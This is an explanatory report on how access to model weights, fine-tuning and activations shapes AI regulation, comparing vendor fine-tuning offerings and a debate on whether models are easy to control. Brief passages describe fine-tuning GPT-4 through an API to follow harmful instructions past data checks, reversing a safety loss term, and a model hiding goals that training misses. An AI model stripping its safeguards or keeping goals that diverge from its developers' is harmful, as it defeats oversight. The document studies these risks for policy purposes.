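# Access to model weights, fine-tuning and activations as a variable in AI regulation

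## What access to a model means and what each level lets people do

In AI regulation, access means what people outside the company that trained a model can see of it, do to it and keep. Some companies offer a model only through a chat window. Others sell it through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model on the company's computers, and some of these companies also let customers train the model further. Still others publish the model as a file. A model that anyone can download is called open-weight. According to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, such models made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large general models that others adapt) in 2025.

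The form of access determines who can supervise a model once it is in use. A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse and close accounts, while nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have copied. But a customer who can only send requests depends on the host for any change in behaviour that requests alone can't produce, including changes that would make the model safer.

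### What is inside a model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes weights as the numbers that represent the strength of each connection. During training, the model makes predictions about example text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the predictions are wrong. After training, the weights stay fixed. Anyone who has the weights and the code describing how the layers connect has a complete copy of the model.

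Activations exist only while the model is running. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) includes the example of "computation", which might be split into "com", "put" and "ation". Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next layer, and these intermediate values are the activations. Questions about aspirin and aircraft produce different activations, even though the model's weights are the same for both.

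In its last step, the model gives a score to every possible next token, and a formula converts the scores into output probabilities. The software then picks a token, usually with some randomness, and the process repeats. A user normally sees only the chosen words, but the probabilities also show which other tokens were likely.

For a given example, the gradient measures how much the model's error would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. Training consists of repeatedly computing gradients and using them to adjust the weights to reduce the error. Fine-tuning resumes this process on a finished model with a much smaller set of new data. The trainer can supply example answers for the model to imitate, score the model's own attempts and reinforce the good ones, or write a new definition of error (a "custom loss function").

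The product people use contains more than the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as the system around it, with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Filters that block harmful requests or answers are part of the system rather than the weights, so someone who runs a downloaded model can leave them out.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

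The usual names for levels of access come from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define them for people who inspect AI systems from outside:

- Black-box access lets a user write inputs, send them and study the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as activations or output probabilities.
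- White-box access is full access, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune.

A user with "de facto white-box" access can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about the model: training data, source code, documentation, and the developer's own test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. A separate empirical literature examines how much access to the weights adds for an auditor.

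Papers define white-box, grey-box and black-box access differently. Casper and colleagues put fine-tuning under white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which Casper also co-authored, puts fine-tuning on a customer's own data under grey-box access and reserves the white-box label for fine-tuning with a custom loss function. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers incident investigation, the typical grey-box investigator is a business that deploys another company's model and has the logs and prompts but no access to the model's internals. Casper and colleagues would call that black-box access with some additional records. A statute that used these terms without defining them would be ambiguous. For regulation, it seems most useful to count hosted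 fine-tuning as grey-box, because the weights never leave the host.

In *Position Paper*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) split access into three questions: which part of the model is accessed, what someone may do with it, and who may do it. The part could be the outputs, the weights or the training data. For what someone may do, Bucknall and Trager separate sampling (sending inputs and collecting outputs), fine-tuning, inspecting and modifying. Someone can modify a model without being able to inspect it. For example, researchers often set the activations of one piece of a model to zero to learn what that piece does, and they can do this without seeing the original values.

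It matters who has access, because a model can be available to one group but not another. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, compares the access of a company's employees with that of outside safety researchers. The company may release its best model months late or never. If outsiders do get the model, it may come with safeguards that don't apply to staff or at a price they can't afford, and they may not be able to fine-tune it as employees do. Outsiders can face any of these limits even with what a contract would call full API access.

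### Two kinds of developer

The word "developer" also covers two groups. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) distinguishes the upstream, or original, developer, which trains a foundation model, from downstream developers, which fine-tune or otherwise modify someone else's model. Downstream developers range from individuals to multinationals, and their number grew quickly from the start. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models went from more than 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year.

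*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what an original developer can do if it keeps the weights to itself: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. The developer loses each of these powers over any copy that someone downloads. Williams and colleagues point out, however, that a downstream developer with only API access may damage a model's safeguards without noticing, and may have no means of repairing them once it does notice. The original developer cannot foresee every modification that thousands of firms will make. Restricted access can therefore keep the company that trained the model in control but not the company whose name is on the product.

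### One firm, five methods

Suppose a firm uses another company's model in software it sells to answer patients' questions about their medicines. The firm wants the model to stop giving dosage advice.

With **prompting**, the firm can place a standing instruction ahead of every question, telling the model never to state a dose and to refer the patient to a pharmacist. This doesn't change the weights, because the model processes the instruction as extra input along with whatever the patient types. The instruction will probably work most of the time, but a patient who rephrases the question or breaks it into smaller steps may still get a dose, just as users sometimes get past the large developers' own safeguards.

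The firm will also struggle to measure how often this happens. If a dose slips through once in 10,000 answers, a test of 1,000 questions has about a 90% chance of finding nothing ($0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.90$). With output probabilities, the firm could check how likely the model was to write a dose at the point in an answer where one would appear, even when it wrote something else. Charnock and colleagues give this as a reason to let evaluators see probabilities instead of making them sample repeatedly.

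**Filtering outputs.** A second program, on the firm's own servers, can hold back any answer that contains a drug name and a quantity. This needs only black-box access, and the firm owns the filter. It will miss instructions such as "two of the white ones at bedtime" and block a harmless recall notice for 500 mg tablets of a named drug. The filter also depends on how the model phrases its answers, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) observes that the host can replace the model behind an API without notice.

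**Hosted fine-tuning.** The firm writes perhaps a thousand exchanges in which a patient asks about a dose and the reply refers them to a pharmacist. It uploads these to the host, which trains the model on them and lets the firm query the resulting private version, but never gives it the weights file. The new behavior is stored in the model's weights, or in a small set of added ones, so it no longer depends on an instruction that a patient can persuade the model to ignore.

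A provider that hosts fine-tuning keeps a good deal of control over the tuned model. Toh and Jain argue that it can detect and revoke a malicious fine-tune, which nobody can do for a downloaded copy. But detection can fail. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 through its API to act on harmful instructions and got past the inspection of their data. They also cite evidence that harmless training data can accidentally weaken a model's other safeguards. A firm that sees only its tuned model's outputs would have trouble noticing this weakening.

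**Changing activations.** If the firm can read and change activations, it can look for a pattern that appears when the model is about to recommend a dose, and suppress that pattern while the model runs. One way to find it is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on activations from answers with and without doses. Bucknall and Trager note that training a probe may not require seeing the exact values, so a host could in principle offer this service while revealing little of the model. The change is easy to reverse because the weights remain untouched. But the same pattern might be active when a patient says they have swallowed twelve tablets and asks whether that is dangerous. Suppressing it could leave the model unable to handle quantities, which would be worse than giving dosage advice.

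**Editing the weights.** With a downloaded copy the firm can use every method above and can also define for itself what counts as an error. In place of plain imitation of example answers it could train on

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda L_{\text{dose}}$$

where the first term measures how far the model strays from good answers in general, the second grows with the probability the model assigns to stating a dose, and $\lambda$ sets how much general quality the firm will give up to be rid of doses. It can freeze some layers so that training leaves them alone, check the internals afterwards, and run the finished version for years knowing that no one will swap it. Williams and colleagues suggest that a developer with the weights may be better placed to find and reduce the risks of its own modifications than one that fine-tuned through an API. A different firm could, of course, flip the sign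 of the last term.

The original developer's remaining options change less gradually between levels of access than the list of methods suggests. The table assumes that the developer hosts the model in every row but the last.

| What the firm does | What the original developer can see | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructions, questions and answers, within the limits of the contract | The model and the hosted safeguards | The account or the model |
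| Filtering outputs on its own servers | The same traffic, but not what the filter blocks | The model, but not the filter | The account or the model; the filter stays |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The training examples and the use of the tuned version as well | The checks on training data and the hosted safeguards | The tuned version as well |
| Changing activations through the host | The changes the firm requests | The tools on offer and the model | The tools, the account or the model |
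| Changing activations or weights in a downloaded copy | Only what the firm reports | Future releases only | Nothing from that copy |

In the last row, the original developer can still sue over a breach of its licence, if it learns of one, and can take the file down so that newcomers have to find it elsewhere. Solaiman and colleagues warn that licences written for a particular model can be hard to enforce.

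### Why the levels do not form one scale

The Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* roughly orders these levels along a line and concludes that the risk of malicious use grows with access. This is plausible for malicious use, but Kembery and colleagues warn that calling access a "spectrum" can suggest that what people can do grows in proportion to access, and in the same way in every field. They see little evidence for either.

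Levels of access can be ranked by how much information they give. Anyone with the weights can compute the output probabilities, and anyone with the probabilities can produce outputs, which is why *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls access to weights strictly stronger. The ability to change a model does not follow this ranking. The medical firm changes the model's behaviour through hosted fine-tuning without seeing the weights, while an auditor with read-only access to the activations sees far more but cannot change the model. Access to training records falls outside the ranking, because a firm can have all of a model's weights and know almost nothing about its training data.

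Someone who can download a model may still lack the means to use it. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between components that are available and those that are accessible, and they give figures from early 2025 for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model with 405 billion weights. At one byte each, the weights fill 405 gigabytes, and running the model required at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 without servers. At the original precision of two bytes per weight, with room for long inputs, it required twelve chips, at $300,000. Full fine-tuning needed 3.25 terabytes of memory, the capacity of about forty such chips. Setting all this up also takes expertise. A small medical firm without the money or the engineers gains nothing from the download itself and may get more done with a good fine-tuning API.

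The barrier is lower than those prices make it look. Small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 already ran on a personal computer in early 2025, and a firm can rent chips by the hour. It can also pay another company to host an open-weight model. This is another exception to the scale of access levels, because the firm has ordinary API access to a model whose weights are public, and the host, which did not train the model, can monitor the firm's use or cut it off.

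### The question and three answers

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that some models might enable acute misuse if their weights were open, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if their weights stayed closed. The question for regulators is whether to base safety rules mainly on the level of access.

Some people argue that restricting access to weights, fine-tuning and activations takes control away from the developers who have to make AI products behave safely. Others argue that regulation must guard the weights, because no one can monitor, repair or recall a copy once it has been released or leaked. A third group considers access secondary and would base rules on a model's capabilities, the company that builds it or how people use it.

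## What fine-tuning and internal access companies offer in late 2026

Companies already limit access to their models. As of early December 2026, OpenAI is a month away from ending its public fine-tuning service. Google lets customers fine-tune several of its smaller Gemini 3 models, but by 23 November it had not announced fine-tuning for Gemini 4. Neither company's tuning service gives customers activations. Developers who want to train a recent model however they like, or study its internals, need an open-weight model.

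### How hosted fine-tuning works

Google's fine-tuning service for Gemini is typical. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer picks a base model and uploads a file of prompts, ideally at least 100 to 500, with the answers it wants. The customer can also choose how many times training goes through the file, how large each adjustment is, and the size of the "adapter", a small set of new weights that training adds to the model while leaving the original weights unchanged.

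The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies its input by a table of weights $W$ with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns. Full fine-tuning would adjust all 64 million numbers in it. LoRA learns two thin tables instead, $B$ with 8,000 rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and 8,000 columns, and the layer then uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

With $r = 16$, training has to find only 256,000 numbers, 0.4% of the original table. Google Cloud offered adapter sizes from 1 to 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and these are probably values of $r$. Small adapters also make the business workable because the host can keep one copy of the large model in memory and apply each customer's adapter when that customer's requests arrive.

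When the job ends, the customer gets the name of its new model and an endpoint, an address on Google's machines where its software can send requests. Versions saved partway through training also come as endpoints, so the customer can compare them. The customer can see measurements of how the training went but never receives the original weights, the adapter, the gradients or the activations.

Google runs a second tuning service, for open-weight models, which gives customers the tuned weights. *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, Google Cloud's guide to that service, describes how the weights are saved to the customer's own storage, from which the customer can export them and run them elsewhere. Training looks much the same in both services. But if Google closed both, a firm could keep offering a product built on a tuned version of Gemma, Google's open-weight family,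 but not one built on a tuned Gemini.

Example answers are only one way to train a model. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains preference tuning, in which the customer supplies pairs of answers and marks the better one in each. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a method in which the customer writes a program, called a grader, that scores the model's attempts, and the host uses the scores to train the model. The firm with the medicines product could write a grader that gives zero to any answer containing a dose. Reinforcement fine-tuning can get expensive, and Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* warns that its service automatically pauses a job once the bill reaches $5,000.

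Tuning can also weaken abilities the customer wanted from the model. Newer models often write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. When a customer trains Gemini 2.5 on example answers, the model learns to skip that step, and Google Cloud suggests turning the reasoning off or down for tuned tasks. That is fine for sorting emails, but if the firm tunes a model to withhold doses, it would want to test carefully whether the model had become worse at answering questions about how two medicines interact.

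### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning platform

OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning in stages, according to its published timetable. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it cut off those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will keep working as long as their base models do, which OpenAI also promised in an email to customers quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on its developer forum.

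On 14 October, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both would shut down on 14 January 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. So a customer that fine-tunes one of these models on the last permitted day can use it for about a week. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although on the same page it promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. In May, one customer had reassured another in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that they could expect six months' notice. Some customers may be able to keep a model running after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity, but they have to negotiate that with OpenAI's sales team.

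Reinforcement fine-tuning ended even earlier in practice. OpenAI supported it only for o4-mini. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 23 October as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its tuned versions, more than ten weeks before the official end of training. Tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano were due to be shut down on the same day.

OpenAI never opened GPT-5 to public fine-tuning. It announced a private beta of reinforcement fine-tuning for the model in October 2025, according to the developer blog youngju.dev (2026). Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, listed GPT-5 reinforcement fine-tuning as "generally available" in June 2026, but with a footnote restricting access to invited customers. GPT-6 came out after OpenAI had begun winding down its fine-tuning platform and had confirmed that it would add no more models to it, according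 to Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. Apart from the open-weight gpt-oss models, the newest OpenAI models that ordinary customers could ever fine-tune are therefore GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both from April 2025. OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models in August 2025, and users can fine-tune all of their parameters (AIwire, 2025).

OpenAI cited a lack of demand. In the email that Sawers quotes, the company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that it was seeing "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". People in the industry whom Sawers quotes mostly agree. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant, thinks fine-tuning works but takes too much money and time and carries too much risk for vendors and users. Laurie Voss, of the AI monitoring company Arize, says a few companies with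 their own training teams and chips are doing more training than ever, while everyone else has moved to improving the prompts, tools and tests around a model.

This is plausible for customers who used fine-tuning to get consistent formatting, which was probably most of them, but less convincing for the rest. In *Allowlist request*, a June 2026 post on Google's developer forum, a company that runs live interviews with AI asked to tune one of Google's smallest models because it had got as far as it could with prompts and needed fast replies. A larger model that follows instructions better doesn't help if it is too slow. The firm with the medicines product wanted training because patients can talk a model out of an instruction. Better instruction-following presumably reduces that problem, but a firm that can only prompt has no way to work on what remains.

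### Google reopens tuning, for its smaller models

Google has slowly been moving the other way. It released the first Gemini 3 model in November 2025, but for about half a year customers could tune nothing newer than Gemini 2.5. In a spring 2026 forum post, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, one customer described running a service on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google planned to shut that model down on 17 June, and the customer had no tunable successor to move to.

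Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list the later releases, starting with a limited preview for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 20 May. Google then previewed two methods for Gemini 3.5 Flash, reinforcement fine-tuning on 15 June, two days before that customer's deadline, and training on example answers on 22 June, five days after it. It made training on example answers generally available for 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite on 19 October, and for 3.8 Flash on 20 November.

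Google is making tuning available sooner after a model's release. Tuning became generally available five months after release for 3.5 Flash and 79 days after release for 3.8 Flash. Google skipped 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, for which the release notes contain no tuning entry.

Every tunable model in the Gemini 3 series is a Flash or Flash-Lite, the names Google uses for its faster and cheaper models. In the 2.5 generation, customers could also tune Pro, the strongest version. The release notes from 19 May to 23 November 2026 contain no tuning entry for any newer Pro model or for Gemini 4. It is too early to infer that Google has refused to allow tuning of Gemini 4, because the first of those models, Gemini 4 Argon, was only 41 days old on 23 November, about half the age at which 3.8 Flash became tunable. The missing Pro models are better evidence that Google is deliberately limiting tuning to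 its smaller models. Access has narrowed relative to the best model Google sells, but perhaps not in absolute terms, since a customer tuning 3.8 Flash today may well end up with a more capable model than one who tuned 2.5 Pro a year ago.

All of this applies to Google's cloud platform for businesses. Individual developers tend to use the simpler Gemini API, which has had no tunable model since May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*. Google said it planned to bring tuning back.

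Google has also reduced what customers can see and set when they only query a model. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked why the output probabilities that 2.5 Flash returned had disappeared. Someone replied that Gemini 3 models no longer return them and that this is "WAI" (working as intended), but gave no reason.

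Models from 3.6 Flash on ignore the "temperature" setting, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, and two related settings. They also reject requests in which the customer writes the beginning of the model's answer. Developers use this technique to force a format, and testers use it to see whether a model will continue a harmful answer.

These losses matter more for testing than for everyday use. Without probabilities, the firm with the medicines product has to collect a huge number of answers to measure rare errors. A statute that grants testers "API access" would give them noticeably less access to Gemini 3.6 Flash than to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

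### Anthropic, Amazon and the rest

Anthropic has offered customers very little fine-tuning. In 2024, Amazon began letting customers tune Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation, on Bedrock, a service that hosts models from several companies. In May 2026, Sawers still listed Claude on Bedrock among the managed tuning services but named no model, so it is unclear whether customers can tune anything newer than Claude 3 Haiku. Anthropic also sells its models on Google's cloud, where the release notes list Claude Fable 5.2 and its recent predecessors as hosted models but don't mention tuning for them.

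Amazon's own Nova models are at the other end of the range among closed models. In December 2025 Amazon offered customers tuning of Nova 2 Lite on example answers and by reinforcement learning. It also launched Nova Forge, which lets customers start from a partly trained Nova model and mix their own data into the later stages of training. This gives them much deeper access than training an adapter on a finished model, but they still run the result on Amazon's machines.

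Meta used to be the best-known publisher of open-weight models, with its Llama family. Its newer Muse models reached Google's cloud in September and November 2026 as hosted previews. Google's list of tunable open-weight models includes several versions of Llama, up to Llama 4 Scout, but no Muse models. xAI's Grok 4.7 is also available on Google's cloud only as a hosted model. The French developer Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025.

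The Chinese models on the same list include Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 Flash. Both are small next to the companies' flagship models. Google also sells distillation as an ordinary cloud product, using the larger GLM 5.2 as a "teacher" whose answers serve as training data for a smaller Qwen or Gemma model. Google hosts DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on its cloud but does not list it for tuning.

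The table compares these offers. Each is described as of the date given, and "hosted" means the weights stay with the provider.

| Model | As of | Who can tune it | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6 | Nov 2026 | Nobody through the public platform | Hosted model |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | June 2026 | Invited customers, by reinforcement | Hosted tuned version |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | Nov 2026 | Existing active customers, until 6 January 2027 | Hosted tuned version, until 14 January 2027 |
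| OpenAI gpt-oss | Aug 2025 | Anyone, by any method | Weights, activations and probabilities |
| Google Gemini 4 | Nov 2026 | No offer announced | Hosted model |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | Nov 2026 | Cloud customers, on example answers | Hosted tuned version |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Flash | Oct 2026 | Cloud customers, on example answers or (preview) by reinforcement | Hosted tuned version, no output probabilities |
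| Google Gemma 4 | Nov 2026 | Anyone, by any method | Weights, activations and probabilities |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 2026 | No offer on Google's cloud | Hosted model |
| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | Bedrock customers, on example answers | Hosted tuned version |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | Dec 2025 | Amazon's cloud customers, on example answers or by reinforcement | Hosted tuned version |
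| Mistral Large 3 | Dec 2025 | Anyone, by any method | Weights, activations and probabilities |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | Oct 2026 | No offer on Google's cloud | Hosted model |
| Meta Muse | Nov 2026 | No offer on Google's cloud | Hosted model (preview) |
| Meta Llama 4 Scout | Nov 2026 | Anyone, by any method | Weights, activations and probabilities |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, GLM 4.7 Flash | Nov 2026 | Anyone, by any method | Weights, activations and probabilities |
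| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Nov 2026 | No offer on Google's cloud | Hosted model there |

### Services that train open-weight models

"Anyone" in the table means anyone with enough chips and skill. Several companies sell both. Fireworks AI's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT* (2026) advertises LoRA training of that Google model on the customer's data, and Fireworks runs the result on dedicated chips. Google's own service goes further and adjusts every weight of some models, up to the size of Llama 3.3 70B.

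A firm that pays a host to fine-tune an open-weight model faces some limits again. On Google's service, a training example can be at most 8,192 tokens long for most open-weight models, and only 2,048 for Llama 4 Scout. The limit for Gemini 2.5 was 131,072. A firm that wanted to train on whole patient leaflets might hit the lower limit. It would then have to split the leaflets or rent chips and train the model itself, which it couldn't do with a closed model like Gemini.

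Tinker, which the start-up Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, gives customers more control over training than most services, which take a file and return a finished model. The customer writes the training program on its own computer and sends a few basic commands over the internet to have Tinker's machines compute the gradients for a batch of examples, update the adapter and produce sample answers. The customer decides what counts as an error, so it could use the two-part formula from the medicines example. It can also download the trained adapter and combine it with the public weights.

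Tinker does not fit neatly into one level of access. As with any hosted service, the customer works through an API, and the company that runs it can see the jobs and refuse a customer. Yet the customer can do nearly everything to the model that someone with the weights could do, and can take away the resulting adapter. Thinking Machines Lab can hand over the adapter without revealing anything secret because the weights of the underlying models are already public.

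Public weights also protect customers when a host stops offering a model. In July 2026, Google announced that it would retire 16 hosted open models on 21 October, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. Customers got three months' notice, the same as OpenAI gave for GPT-4.1. But they could move the same model to another host or to their own machines, while a company with a tuned GPT-4.1 has to start again with a different model.

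### Access to activations

The largest academic service for reading and changing activations is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation. It keeps large open-weight models running on shared machines, which saves university groups the cost of the chips. A researcher writes a short program with a companion tool called NNsight. The program might run the model on a sentence, stop at the fortieth layer, copy the activations there, set some of them to zero and let the model finish. NDIF runs the program and sends back only the values the researcher asked for.

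Neuronpedia is a free website that lets people explore a model's activations without programming. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to break activations down into thousands of separate patterns. Many of the patterns correspond to something recognisable, such as legal language or a particular city. The site shows which texts set off each pattern and, for some models, lets visitors turn a pattern up or down and see how the answers change. The firm with the medicines product could use the site to find out whether a Gemma model has a usable pattern for dosage, but could not run its product there.

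There have been commercial versions too. Goodfire, which specialises in studying model internals, launched an API in December 2024 that let customers search for and adjust such patterns in two Llama models.

All three built on open-weight models. They make access to activations cheaper and easier, but anyone with enough hardware could already read the same activations from a downloaded copy. NDIF shows that a host can run other people's experiments on a model's internals and return selected results without sending out the weights, so technical difficulty can't be the main reason OpenAI and Google don't sell such a service for their best models. A closed developer would also have to worry that a customer who collects enough activations may learn how to copy parts of the model, which is not a concern for NDIF because its models can already be downloaded.

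### Product decisions, safety policy and law

Most of the narrowing seems to come from product decisions. OpenAI cited demand as its reason for ending fine-tuning. Within a month of that announcement, it also announced the end of its platform for testing prompts, its visual tool for building agents and its store of reusable prompts. None of these gave deeper access to a model, and the closures are consistent with a company clearing out little-used developer products.

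Cost probably played a part as well. Some commenters on the OpenAI forum guessed that the company needed the chips for other things. Under Google's pricing, a customer that reserves capacity uses up its allowance faster with a tuned Gemini 3 model than with the untuned one, which suggests that tuned versions are more expensive to serve.

Legal requirements are unlikely to explain the limits on tuning. Neither OpenAI's notices nor Google's release notes cite any. Google also expanded its tuning service while OpenAI was closing its own, and offers it from both American and European data centres. If a law in either place had required OpenAI to close its service, it would have applied to Google too.

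Safety policy shows mainly in decisions about who gets a model. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* describes how customers had to upload pictures of their identity documents and faces when OpenAI first opened reinforcement fine-tuning to the public. Google offers special versions of Gemini 4 for defensive cybersecurity only to organisations it has approved. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which came to Google's cloud in September 2026, lifts some of Claude's default restrictions for verified organisations doing the same kind of work.

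In these cyber programmes, the developer adapts the model itself and gives approved customers a version that refuses less. The customers get no new way to change the model. This may be all a bank's security team needs. A customer whose needs the developer did not foresee has to wait for the developer to make a version for it, or train an open-weight model.

OpenAI and Microsoft may have limited GPT-5 tuning to invited customers because each customer needs a lot of help, because chips were short, or because reinforcement training on a strong model could produce something dangerous. A company that worries about customers training away its safeguards has little incentive to say so in an email to them, and "fewer use cases" is an easier reason to give. Google also has a commercial reason to withhold output probabilities, which make a model easier to distil, whether or not it has a safety reason.

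On 17 November 2026, Google widened access to AlphaGenome, its model for predicting the effects of genetic variants, by dropping the approval step. Any Google Cloud customer can now deploy it.

These changes are awkwardly fast for regulation. New customers could still sign up to tune GPT-4.1 in the first week of May 2026, but by the end of January 2027 neither the service nor the model will exist. A law to license hosted fine-tuning of the leading models would have missed most of that fine-tuning if it had taken two years to pass.

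## The argument that restricting access takes control away from developers

If safe products depend on the people who build them being able to correct the model, then rules that narrow their access could make AI less safe. The argument combines ideas from three AI researchers who wrote in 2023: Quintin Pope, Nora Belrose and Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. It runs roughly as follows:

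1. People can steer a model by prompting it, by training it, or by changing its activations while it runs.
2. Training and changes to activations give stronger control than prompting, because they act directly on the numbers that produce the behaviour.
3. Both require the weights, or a host that sells fine-tuning and access to activations.
4. A downstream developer who has neither can only prompt.
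5. Rules that narrow access therefore leave strong control over AI with the few companies that train the leading models.

### Three ways to steer a model

Pope's list of methods came from a comparison with how people influence each other. They mostly use something like prompting, such as offers, threats, arguments and emotional appeals. Parents and schools also attempt a crude kind of training. People rarely intervene directly in someone else's brain, and they do it clumsily. Pope's example is getting a person drunk to make them more agreeable.

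He argued that all three methods work much better on an AI model. A developer can try thousands of prompts on a model that remembers none of the earlier attempts, can choose exactly what training rewards, and can test the result in millions of situations. Access to the internals improves even prompting, because someone who can compute gradients can search for the wording that pushes a particular model hardest towards a given answer, while a customer with only an API has to guess.

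The list leaves out the software around the model. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, points out that two developers could build a scam-call operation and a nurse-advice hotline on the same open model. The two would differ in the surrounding program, which determines what the application can access, remember and do. The medicines firm's dose filter is a program of this kind. It works without access to the weights, so a developer who lacks that access can still do more than write prompts.

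Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, thinks power is moving from the weights to this outer layer. If he is right, both supporters and opponents of restricting weights put too much emphasis on them.

### The white-box argument

Belrose calls neural networks white boxes because whoever holds one can read and change every number inside it. Her main example is the gradient. Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights of a model and $L(\theta)$ for its error on some training examples. One step of training is

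$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

where the gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ contains one number per weight and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Someone who could only watch the error would have to nudge each weight separately and run the model again, which for a model with 9 billion weights means about 9 billion runs. The standard algorithm, backpropagation, works backwards through the layers and finds all 9 billion numbers for roughly the cost of three runs. Nobody can do anything similar to a brain. Adults who want to raise a kind child offer role models, rewards and punishments, and sometimes the child does the opposite.

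Belrose also drew a bolder conclusion, that training is almost impossible to trick. If a model were secretly planning to kill its users, the planning would use some of its capacity without improving its answers, so training would tend to remove the planning and use that capacity to improve the answers.

This claim seems too strong. The gradient $\nabla L$ measures error only on the training examples, so a tendency that never affects the model's answers to those examples has little or no effect on it. The medicines firm could train on a thousand English exchanges until the model never gave a dose, and still find that it gives one to a patient who writes in Tagalog.

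In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a reply to an essay by Belrose and Pope, Nate Soares (2023) objected that there is a "huge gap between having the weights and understanding" what goes on inside a model. He expected research on internals to close the gap slowly, and expected people to learn from it how to build more capable models before they learned how to build safe ones. Pope answered in the comments that Soares had misread the argument, which was that optimising a system with access to its internals controls it better than optimising it without that access, even if the person doing it doesn't understand how the system works.

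Pope is right on the narrow point, since companies routinely train models to refuse requests without knowing which weights produce the refusals. But a developer also needs to know whether the model will still behave as trained in situations the training didn't cover. Soares worried that a model's motives could match its developers' wishes during training but diverge from them once the conditions, or the model's abilities, change. A developer who can't interpret the weights has to check for this divergence mainly by testing the model's behaviour, as an API customer does.

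Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, was tired of the terms "white box" and "black box" and proposed two facts that everyone could accept. First, explaining satisfactorily why a language model wrote "apple" and not "banana" might take decades of work, whereas the designers of an aircraft that pitches left in thin air could soon explain why it does so. Second, anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and activations and run gradient descent on it, which is impossible even with a mouse's brain. A downstream developer with access to the weights can therefore change a model well before being able to understand it.

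### How prompting does in tests

A direct comparison of the methods counts against the claim that prompting is the weakest. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested them on two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Using lists of 500 concepts, it measured how well each method could work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the models' answers to ordinary instructions. Prompting came first and fine-tuning second. Most methods that changed activations did worse, although one that the team had devised itself was competitive.

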